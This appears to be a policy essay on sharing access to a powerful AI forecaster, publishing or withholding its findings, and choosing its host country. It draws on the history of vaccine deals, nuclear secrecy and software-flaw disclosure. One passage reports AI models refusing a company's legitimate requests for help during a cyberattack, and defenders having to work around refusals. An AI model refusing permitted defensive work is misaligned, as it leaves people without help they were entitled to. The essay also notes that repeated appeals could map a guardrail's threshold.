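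In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a trade called the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that receive the viruses sign contracts with WHO, in which vaccine makers typically promise to donate or cheaply sell about a tenth of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic. Companies also contribute a total of about $28 million a year to pandemic preparation.

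No flu pandemic has tested these contracts. They also have a gap, because a company that works from a published genetic sequence may never need a physical sample and so may never have to sign one.

Countries that don't help govern a Predictor could try a similar trade, offering hospital records or crop trial data in return for a guaranteed share of its answers. They would need a signed contract before sending the data, because the custodian would have much less reason to bargain once it had trained the model on that data.

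### COVAX, where rich buyers went first

WHO and two vaccine organizations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. Each country was to get enough doses for 20 percent of its people before any country got more. The target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

Rich governments signed their own contracts with manufacturers and took most of the early supply. COVAX relied heavily on a factory in India, and India largely stopped exporting vaccine in spring 2021, during a severe wave of infections. COVAX delivered a little over 900 million doses by the end of the year, less than half its target. By then roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a first dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, but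 many arrived long after they would have done the most good.

COVAX's equal formula entitled Canada to doses even though it had ordered several times as many as it needed, and Canada took them in early 2021.

COVAX could not stop its members from buying vaccines elsewhere. A promise of 20 percent of a Predictor's time would be similarly weak if the custodian's funders could book time on it first.

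### Who got Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company would not release it publicly. Instead, it chose who could use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organizations responsible for critical software got access. These choices were sensible because a flaw in Google's or Apple's software can affect billions of people. But Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Anthropic announced no outside panel to compare its partners with other candidates.

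Anthropic also charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for access. It promised up to $100 million in credits, which would be up to $500,000 each if divided evenly among 200 organizations.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after working with existing partners and the US government, among others. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements. Counting the people affected makes sense for protecting shared software, but an island state could lose its whole power grid in an attack that affected far fewer than 100 million people.

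NDTV's *India Among 15 Countries Granted Access To Anthropic's Powerful 'Mythos' AI* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries gaining access. None of these seven is in Africa or Latin America, though the list is incomplete. Canada's government got access through its cybersecurity agency, and AI Minister Solomon called this "an important step" for the country's defenders. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* pointed out that Canada now depended on the will of an American company.

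Access also turned out to depend on the American government. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5, the next version, and from Fable 5, a version for the public. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

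Some partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join them but now learned that it could not. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that outsiders did not know the exact criteria. Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* quoted Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". He also said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

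American organizations got Mythos 5 back first. By 27 June, the US government had cleared Anthropic to restore it to some of them (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received it only in September, after months of negotiation, and did not get Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original model, did not get 5.1 either, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

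OpenAI gave the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government, but that OpenAI would not name the other organizations. Even the ordinary version went first to organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security professionals. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that paying customers complained and Altman apologized.

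Daybreak is more open than Anthropic's scheme in one respect, because individuals and organizations can apply. Approved users must prove their identity, accept monitoring, promise in writing to follow the rules and stick to approved uses. There are two tiers, Blue for general defensive work and Red for specialist models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of both tiers on a set of advanced requests. A specialist model in the Red tier completed 95 percent of them. The general model in the Blue tier completed 2 percent, barely more than the 1.5 percent it completed for ordinary users. A custodian could therefore truthfully say that a country has access while refusing nearly all the questions that country most wants answered.

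### Dividing 1,000 hours

Suppose a custodian has 1,000 hours of Predictor time to give away, and four countries submit five projects. All the numbers here are invented.

| Project | Hours wanted | Merit score | Expected lives saved | Hours by merit | Hours by national share | Hours by lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion materials (rich country) | 600 | 9.2 | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
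| Alzheimer's drug (same rich country) | 400 | 8.8 | 6,000 | 400 | 250 | 200 |
| Hardier wheat (middle-income country) | 300 | 7.5 | 9,000 | 0 | 250 | 300 |
| Malaria vaccine (poor country) | 500 | 6.9 | 40,000 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Flood forecasts (island state) | 100 | 6.0 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If hours are allocated by scientific merit, the rich country gets all of them. If they are divided equally, each country gets 250. The rich country spends its hours on the Alzheimer's drug, and the island needs only 100, so 150 go unused unless somebody reassigns them. If the aim is to save the most lives, the custodian ranks projects by expected lives saved per hour. The malaria vaccine comes first with 80, followed by wheat with 30 and the Alzheimer's drug with 15, and the island gets nothing.

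If a project that gets half its hours does half as much good, the expected number of lives saved is 7,000 when hours are allocated by merit, 31,750 by national share and 52,000 under the last rule. The last rule scores highest because it uses lives saved as its measure. That measure leaves out the value of cheap energy from fusion, which in 50 years might matter more than anything else on the list.

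Applicants could game all of these rules. A rich laboratory can hire proposal writers, and a friend on the panel may recognize its project even without a name. With national shares, a drug company could open an office on the island and apply for the 150 spare hours, or the island's government could sell them to the highest bidder.

Estimates of lives saved are the easiest to inflate. Suppose the malaria team got its figure of 40,000 by claiming a 10 percent chance of saving 400,000 people. If the real chance is 1 percent, the project saves 8 lives an hour, ranks behind the wheat and the Alzheimer's drug, and gets 300 hours. Exaggerating tenfold would have gained the team another 200 hours. The custodian could ask the Predictor itself for the probability of success, which would be a good use of an honest forecaster. But whoever worded the question would have a lot of influence over who got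 the hours.

### The case for wide access and the case against

Countries outside the custodian's circle would share the risks of a powerful AI without having chosen them. They may also have supplied some of its training data, and few could build a substitute. The Mail & Guardian opinion article *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026) says that only 32 countries host advanced specialized data centres and that Africa and Latin America together have less than 3 percent of the world's computing capacity. Primus's *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme warning that AI will probably widen the gaps between countries unless governments act. It adds that in Africa AI often arrives as a donor's pilot project or a system that an outside vendor controls. Access to a Predictor could easily come on the same terms.

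European researchers drew different conclusions from the June order, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build its own models because the United States can switch off American ones at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete and should get access through contracts, backed by investment in data centres and credible threats over trade. Europe's large market gives it leverage, but most African countries have much less, so Röttger's strategy would work for them only if they bargained together.

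The security risk grows with the number of users. Suppose each vetted organization has an independent 0.1 percent chance a year of misusing its access or having its password stolen. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5 percent. With 200 it is 18 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so a policy of admitting only perfectly safe users cannot last.

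Restricting access can also harm people with legitimate uses. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's models refused Hugging Face's requests for help, so the company turned to an open Chinese model, Forlini reports. Some security researchers make a similar complaint about the Blue tier, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. They say attackers can use open models with the guardrails removed, while approved defenders still have to work around refusals.

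Restricting access by nationality is a crude way to manage the risk. As written, the June order shut out Anthropic's foreign engineers but would have let an American criminal keep access. Nationality has some relevance, because a government can arrest its own citizens more easily than foreigners abroad, but the danger depends much more on the question than on the nationality of the person asking it. Almost nothing a flood ministry needs to ask would help anyone build a weapon, so varying access by subject, as Davidson and colleagues propose, would let every country ask about floods.

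### Reserved shares, lotteries and appeals

A reserved share can protect weaker applicants without abandoning merit. The European Space Agency helped to pay for Hubble, and in return its member states' astronomers are guaranteed at least 15 percent of the observing time. They have usually won more than that in open competition, so the guarantee has taken little time from other astronomers. A share for poor countries would probably displace some stronger projects at first, because fewer of those countries' projects would win on merit alone. The countries would also need money for training and proposal writing, or much of their share would go unused. The custodian should also forbid them to sell their hours.

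A lottery is a good way to choose between proposals of similar quality. Reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but not the 40th best from the 45th. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants by lottery since 2013, after reviewers remove the proposals that fall short. A lottery leaves less room for favouritism, but a large laboratory can improve its chances by submitting more proposals. If it submits 10 of the 30 in the draw, it can expect a third of the awards, so the custodian would have to limit entries. The custodian should also screen every project for danger before the draw.

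Appeals are the weakest part of what companies did in 2026. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced an independent body that could overrule a refusal. ENISA had to negotiate for months. The other route was a court, and Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reported a lawsuit against the US government over the June restrictions. Lawsuits are much too slow for a company under attack or a hospital with dying patients.

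A custodian could keep a small panel on call, independent of the staff who refused the request, to rule on appeals within hours. The panel would have to be careful about giving reasons, because someone planning an attack could appeal repeatedly with slightly different wording and learn where the guardrail's threshold is.

### Answering without giving access

Some people need a powerful AI's answers more than they need direct access to it. OpenAI now uses its own models to check open-source software for flaws, free of charge, and reports what it finds. One search, which cost $1.2 million, produced patches for 948 possible flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, The Vanguard USA reports. Anyone who runs Linux can benefit, including people in countries that no AI company has approved for access.

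A Predictor's custodian could answer questions on request, much as the fuel bank in Kazakhstan supplies fuel. A health ministry, for example, would send in a question, the custodian's staff would put it to the model, and the ministry would get the checked answer. The Luxembourg Income Study has worked in a similar way for decades with confidential household surveys. Researchers send in their programs, and the study's staff run them and return the results without letting anyone see the individual records.

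But the ministry would have to reveal its question to the custodian. A drug company that asks about 30 compounds tells the custodian what it is developing, and a government that asks how long its grain would last in a blockade reveals that it fears one. If the host state could read the questions, rival governments might refuse to send any. The custodian could encrypt the logs and let only auditors from several countries open them together, but its software would still have to read each question to answer it.

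## Should its discoveries be published or kept secret?

When the custodian answers a health ministry's question, somebody still has to decide who else may see the answer. Most findings will be harmless, but some will not. Suppose the Predictor helps to find a weakness in an encryption method that banks use to protect payments. The custodian has five choices, which run from the most open to the most closed:

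1. Publish everything, including how to exploit the weakness.
2. Publish the result without the method, by warning people to stop using the encryption but not explaining how to break it.
3. Share the details only with vetted parties, such as banks and their software suppliers.
4. Delay publication until the banks have switched to something safer.
5. Have a government classify the finding, so that anyone who leaks it risks prison.

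Something close to this example happened in 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI releases, noted on his blog that Anthropic had found cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview after spending $100,000 on tokens.

### When true knowledge does harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several types. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. An idea hazard is a general idea that a skilled person could turn into something dangerous without further help. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous option that is already public, which saves an attacker from searching through countless options to find the best one.

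Leaving out the method works well against a data hazard but badly against an idea hazard. For example, every capable attacker would learn where to look from a warning about the banks' encryption. Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A list of the questions that the Predictor's guardrail had blocked would be dangerous for this reason, even without answers.

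Bostrom also argues that a country can harm itself by making discoveries it intends to keep secret. If it can stay only about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals before its secrets leak, faster research gives both it and its rivals more destructive weapons sooner without increasing its lead. A custodian should therefore refuse some questions, even if it trusts itself to keep the answers secret.

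Bostrom's "Information Hazards" lists ways that knowledge can cause harm, but deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Secrecy also harms people, such as patients who die while the AI's custodian withholds a finding about a vaccine.

### Secrecy about the atom

In early 1939, weeks after German chemists reported splitting the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and Europe to stop publishing research on whether this could start a chain reaction, because he feared a German bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris did not, and published its results in March. That one laboratory's decision defeated the plan, and Szilard and Fermi then published their own results.

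A second attempt in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe, went much better. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send sensitive papers to a committee, which asked the authors to delay publication. Several of the papers came out after the war with their original submission dates, so the authors kept credit for being first. American physicists also withheld their measurements of graphite, a possible reactor material. German physicists got a misleading result for graphite and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

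In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals. He took this as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter was not the only warning, since Soviet spies had already reported on the Allied work, but it is a good example of the problem Bostrom describes.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary secrecy with law. It makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone creates it until the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The US government interprets the law as covering even private citizens who have never seen a classified document. On that interpretation, a Predictor's answer about warhead design would be secret as soon as it appeared on a screen in the United States, whoever asked for it. A similar law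 for biology would be much harder to write, because the same experiment can help people make a vaccine or a weapon.

The government tested the rule in March 1979 by suing to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and said he had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication while the case went on. The dispute encouraged other people to look for the same information, and researchers found that the government had mistakenly put revealing reports on open library shelves. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government may use the rule to block publication.

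### Basic research and bird flu

By the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open university research, and some wanted to restrict work that was not classified. President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with a directive, NSDD-189, under which the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work.

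Relying on classification leaves officials less room to pressure scientists informally, since it requires a formal decision under known rules. But Reagan's directive covers only research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish, and it excludes work that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons. It also doesn't require anyone to publish, so a private custodian could keep all of the Predictor's findings secret without violating it.

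The policy had a hard test in 2011, when two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, wanted to publish in *Science* and *Nature* their work on versions of H5N1 bird flu they had made. These versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials would give those details to people with a good reason to see them.

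Nobody could set up a system in time to share the papers only with approved recipients. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and stop hundreds of recipients from passing the papers on. They also had to consider countries like Indonesia, which had supplied virus samples and had an obvious claim to the results. In February 2012 a WHO meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously to publish the Wisconsin paper and 12 to 6 to publish the Dutch one. Both had appeared by the end of June.

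By the time the board met, the teams had written up their experiments and many people already knew the main result. A custodian could avoid this by deciding, when it approves a project and before anyone puts a question to the Predictor, who will see the findings. It should also set up its system for vetted sharing in advance, since the H5N1 officials had to improvise one while two journals waited.

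### Telling software makers about flaws

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret to spy on the software's users. The United States decides through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it and how useful the flaw is for intelligence. The rules favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

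Events earlier in 2017 had shown how much harm a bad decision could do. The National Security Agency had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years. It warned Microsoft only after someone stole the tools that exploited the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March, and the thieves published the tools in April. In May, criminals used them in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England.

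The National Security Agency also provides the board's secretariat, so an agency that benefits from keeping flaws secret helps run the process for disclosing them. Outsiders have very little information to check the results. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept secret.

Private researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker first and set a deadline for going public. Google's Project Zero gives makers 90 days to produce a fix, then normally waits another 30 so that users can install it. In July 2025 Google added a rule that within a week of reporting a flaw, it would announce the report and name the product, but give no technical details. It applied the rule on a trial basis to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws. OpenAI's 2025 policy for flaws found by its own systems sets no fixed deadline by default, because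 the company expects to find many and does not want to pressure developers.

Suppose an AI finds 200 flaws in a program whose volunteers can fix five a week. Publishing the flaws after a 90-day deadline would expose about 135 that hadn't been fixed. Without a deadline, however, a slow company could leave its customers at risk for years. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel produced patches along with the reports, which eases the problem considerably, though somebody still has to check each patch. A weakness in an encryption method is harder to fix, because thousands of organizations may have to replace the method and no single company can do it for them.

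### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is among the safest fields of research, so OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 show how a company releases AI discoveries when danger is hardly an issue. On 8 September it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, with a written proof and a computer-checkable version (OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026)). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that in the same month OpenAI claimed an unreleased model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but did not say which.

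By then, OpenAI had asked some mathematicians to form an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, with nine unpaid members and no power over any company's decisions (AGMAI). One member, the mathematician Martin Hairer, wrote that its members had accepted no limits on what they say in public beyond "the obvious confidentiality requirements" (Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*).

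The group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. It warned that this could create a two-tier system in which the companies get ahead of everyone else in the field, according to The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this*. It also wanted existing results to be released quickly, along with the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs.

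On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. OpenAI followed part of the advice. It published the number of problems attempted and the average amount of computing per result, but not the prompts or the amount of computing each result took, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. It also did not release the model.

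Outsiders found mistakes quickly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because one had a sign error and the other two relied on it (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised 14 more (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). About 42 percent of the main results came with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT worried about the rest and wanted OpenAI to publish its thousands of failed attempts too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Those failures would help others judge which kinds of problems the model gets wrong.

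Publishing a result does not guarantee that anyone can understand it. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said the paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that a journal would have thrown it away. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts at once "a demonstration of power" (AHM (2026)). That is too harsh, since the alternative was for OpenAI to withhold the results, but experts in these fields cannot check so many manuscripts quickly.

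A Predictor's findings would be harder to check than a Lean proof, because most of them would be probabilities. If the Predictor gives a 90 percent chance that a compound will shrink tumours and the compound fails, the estimate may still have been right. Outsiders would need to see a large batch of answers and check, for example, that about 900 of 1,000 claims rated at 90 percent turned out to be true. This test would not work if the custodian published only the predictions that came true.

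### A month of secrecy over Yang–Mills

OpenAI took a different approach three weeks later. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. But it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who would decide what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI had convened the committee itself. The mathematicians' advisory group urged OpenAI to release the proof immediately, Peter Woit of Columbia University noted on his blog in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

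On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but still did not publish the readable proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). Woit reported in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours other people were using AI agents to work out their own explanations from the code. As AI improves, publishing a result without its method will do less to keep the method secret.

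The committee released everything on 25 November and defended the delay. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that the committee's check had been useful. It found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to support its claim, and that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. They favoured a short, fixed hold on such material so that reviewers can publish an assessment with it. But they concluded that physicists should settle the policy on delays in an open discussion, and that the group applying the policy should not write it.

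Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the secrecy had protected OpenAI's claims. OpenAI had already announced the proof, and for a month nobody outside the committee could challenge it. He is right about that month, even if the committee acted in good faith. A custodian that holds back evidence for review should normally hold back the announcement too, unless the danger is urgent and people need a warning before they can have the proof.

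### Can Bengio's secrecy serve a global public good?

Bengio's 2023 plan for a network of laboratories would keep most of their research confidential, partly so that attackers could not study the defences. He also expects a rogue AI's builders to rely on the latest published research, so a defender who publishes every advance in capability can never get ahead of them. He compared this confidentiality to that of military research, with a rogue AI as the opponent instead of another country.

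LawZero, by contrast, believes that AI should be "cultivated as a global public good". The two positions are compatible if the public good is what the AI produces. For example, a finding about malaria could be published while the method for training a stronger Predictor stayed secret. Bengio also expected some of the laboratories' safety methods to be shared with every country.

It is difficult to decide whether to publish discoveries that improve both safety and capability. A better way to train an honest Predictor would be a safety method that every AI company ought to adopt, but it could also help somebody build a rogue AI. LawZero has so far published its theory openly, which makes sense while the theory needs critics and no powerful model exists. Bengio has not set out a rule for when to stop publishing.

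Secrecy can also leave a defence's faults undiscovered. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In 2018 the computer scientists Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences against images designed to fool AI systems. They defeated six completely and one partly. If the inventors had kept those defences secret, people might have trusted them until an attacker found the same faults.

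A sensible compromise would be to publish the general design of the guardrail and withhold only details that would directly help an attacker, such as the exact thresholds and the refused questions. Outside experts could attack a test copy under supervision. Bengio's argument for secrecy is stronger for advances in capability, because publishing those helps a rival immediately and does not necessarily improve anyone's defences.

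### The person who decides also benefits

A custodian may have self-interested reasons to delay publishing a discovery. One that found a cheap new battery material could make a fortune by patenting it before telling anyone. A defence ministry would want to keep an encryption weakness to itself. OpenAI was deciding how to present its mathematical results while preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. Each could give a respectable reason for delay, and outsiders could not easily tell whether that was the real reason.

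American courts have struggled with the same problem. After a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted this claim in 1953 without reading the report. About half a century later, one victim's daughter obtained the declassified report and found that it discussed poor maintenance at length but contained little that looked secret. Later judges thought the Air Force might still have had honest reasons for its claim in 1953, and they declined to reopen the case.

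Even a board of experts can have this problem. The US National Institutes of Health had paid for both H5N1 studies and ran the advisory board's office. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the March 2012 meeting to produce a vote for publication. The suspected bias here was towards openness, so designing a panel only to resist secrecy would be a mistake.

### A review panel with a deadline

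An independent panel could see the secret material on the public's behalf. Neither of the two groups that dealt with OpenAI in 2026 had both the independence and the power such a panel needs. The physicists had the evidence and the power to release it, but OpenAI had chosen them. The mathematicians were more independent, but OpenAI kept testing advanced problems on its private model despite their advice. A Predictor's panel should have full access and the power to order publication. It should be appointed by someone other than the custodian, perhaps the scientific academies of several countries, and its members should hold no shares or patents that depend on the findings.

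A date for reconsideration is not enough by itself. Since 1951 the US government has been able to order inventors to keep patent applications secret for up to a year at a time. It can renew the orders indefinitely, and about 6,000 have been in force in recent years. A stronger rule would make a finding public on the set date unless the panel votes to keep it secret. If a nine-member panel needs six votes to act and five members favour publication, the finding would come out under this rule but stay secret if publication required the vote.

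Some findings should not be published by default, because nobody can take back a dangerous finding once it is out. The panel could publish commercial and scientific results by default, after a hold of perhaps 60 days. It could keep the few findings that could help someone kill many people secret until a majority agreed to release them, and members who had not voted the last time would review the decision every year. Software flaws would fall between these two groups, since a fix usually removes most of the danger.

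Such a panel would soon have too much to read. The physicists took 15 days to approve their first proof. At that pace, one panel would need about 15 years to review the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October. Most findings are much simpler than Yang–Mills, but the panel would still have to let staff clear routine results so that it could concentrate on the rest.

Outsiders could partly check the panel's work without seeing its secrets. The panel could publish how many findings it is holding, how long it has held each one and how often it has sided with the custodian. It should describe subjects only in broad terms, such as "biology", to avoid drawing attention to dangerous research. The custodian could publish a digital fingerprint of each secret finding on the day it is discovered, so that its discoverers could prove they were first when the finding came out.

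Whatever the panel and the custodian decided, a government could still block publication by refusing an export licence. In 2012, the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch H5N1 team, to get one before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence that April.

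## Which country should host it?

The Dutch government could make Fouchier apply for an export licence because he worked in Rotterdam. Officials in any host country could make similar demands of a Predictor's custodian, so the founders need to consider which government they would rather deal with.

### What a host state can reach

If a custodian keeps its staff, offices and computers in one country, police there can search the offices and arrest the staff. A court can order the custodian to hand over a copy of the weights. The government can tell banks to freeze the custodian's accounts, and it can require a permit before the weights leave the country.

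In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the unpublished weights of very large models to much of the world. The next administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

A host also decides who may enter. The International Criminal Court's member states planned to hold their 2026 assembly in New York but moved it to The Hague because American sanctions and visa restrictions might have kept out court officials and some delegates, according to Libnanews' *CPI*. A host could keep out a custodian's foreign inspectors in the same way.

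A custodian may have to deal with several governments at once, because its parts can be in different countries:

- The legal seat is the country under whose law the custodian exists. Its legislature can change the rules for choosing directors.
- The country where the weights are stored can seize them, even if the legal seat is elsewhere. This includes any country with a backup copy.
- Suppliers of chips and cloud services have to obey their own governments. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can make an American cloud company hand over data it controls, even if the data are on a server abroad.
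- Staff remain citizens of their home countries, which can forbid them to work for the custodian.

### Headquarters agreements

An international organization can protect itself from its host with a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which the host gives up some of its usual powers. The International Criminal Court has had one with the Netherlands since 2008. Dutch police may not enter the Court's premises without its consent, except in an emergency such as a fire. Dutch courts cannot hear lawsuits against it or seize its property, and nobody may search its archives. If a Predictor's custodian had the same protection, the police could not use an ordinary search warrant to get the weights.

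Governments accept these limits because an international organization belongs to many states, and the other members do not want the host to control it. An ordinary nonprofit, which belongs to no state, exists under the host's law and has no special immunity.

Some private bodies have obtained immunity anyway. Switzerland granted it to the International Committee of the Red Cross and to Gavi, one of the organizations behind COVAX. Canadian law is narrower, but it lets the cabinet grant immunity to an organization with only two member governments, even if no treaty created it. Canada and Germany could therefore set up a small joint organization to hold the AI's weights, while LawZero continued the research as a nonprofit. Montreal already hosts the UN's civil aviation agency under a headquarters agreement.

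Immunity also protects an organization that has done something wrong. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and about 10,000 people died, but American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN was immune. If a manager at an immune custodian sold the AI's answers to a friend, the police would need the custodian's permission to investigate. The agreement should therefore require the custodian to lift immunity when there is good evidence of a crime, and the member governments, not the managers, should make that decision.

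### SWIFT's copy in Virginia

Banks send each other instructions for international payments through SWIFT, a cooperative they own that is based near Brussels. SWIFT used to store every message at two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, in case one broke down. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas (legal orders to produce evidence) for data at the Virginia centre so that it could trace terrorists' money. It did not need Belgium's permission. The public found out from newspapers in June 2006.

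SWIFT had negotiated limits on the Treasury's searches and brought in outside auditors to check them. Belgium's privacy commission still concluded in 2006 that SWIFT had broken data-protection law, though it later closed the case. At the end of 2009 SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland, so messages sent within Europe no longer had to be stored in Virginia.

The Treasury then needed the European Union's agreement to keep getting those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first deal in February 2010 and approved a revised one in July, under which the EU police agency Europol checks each American request. Moving the data gave Europeans some control over American access but did not end it. A Predictor's custodian should likewise assume that any government with a backup on its soil could demand to see it, and should encrypt the backup and keep the key in a different country.

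In 2018 the United States put pressure on SWIFT that did not depend on where SWIFT kept its data. The United States had restored sanctions on Iran, despite the EU's opposition, and in August the EU extended its blocking statute to cover them. The statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks in November. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but it also risked American penalties if it refused.

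### A Swiss firm with secret owners

Many governments would probably trust a Swiss custodian more than an American one. They trusted Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages, for similar reasons. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, reportedly reached a "gentlemen's understanding" with American intelligence that began with a 1951 meeting at a Washington club (National Security Archive, 2020). The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970.

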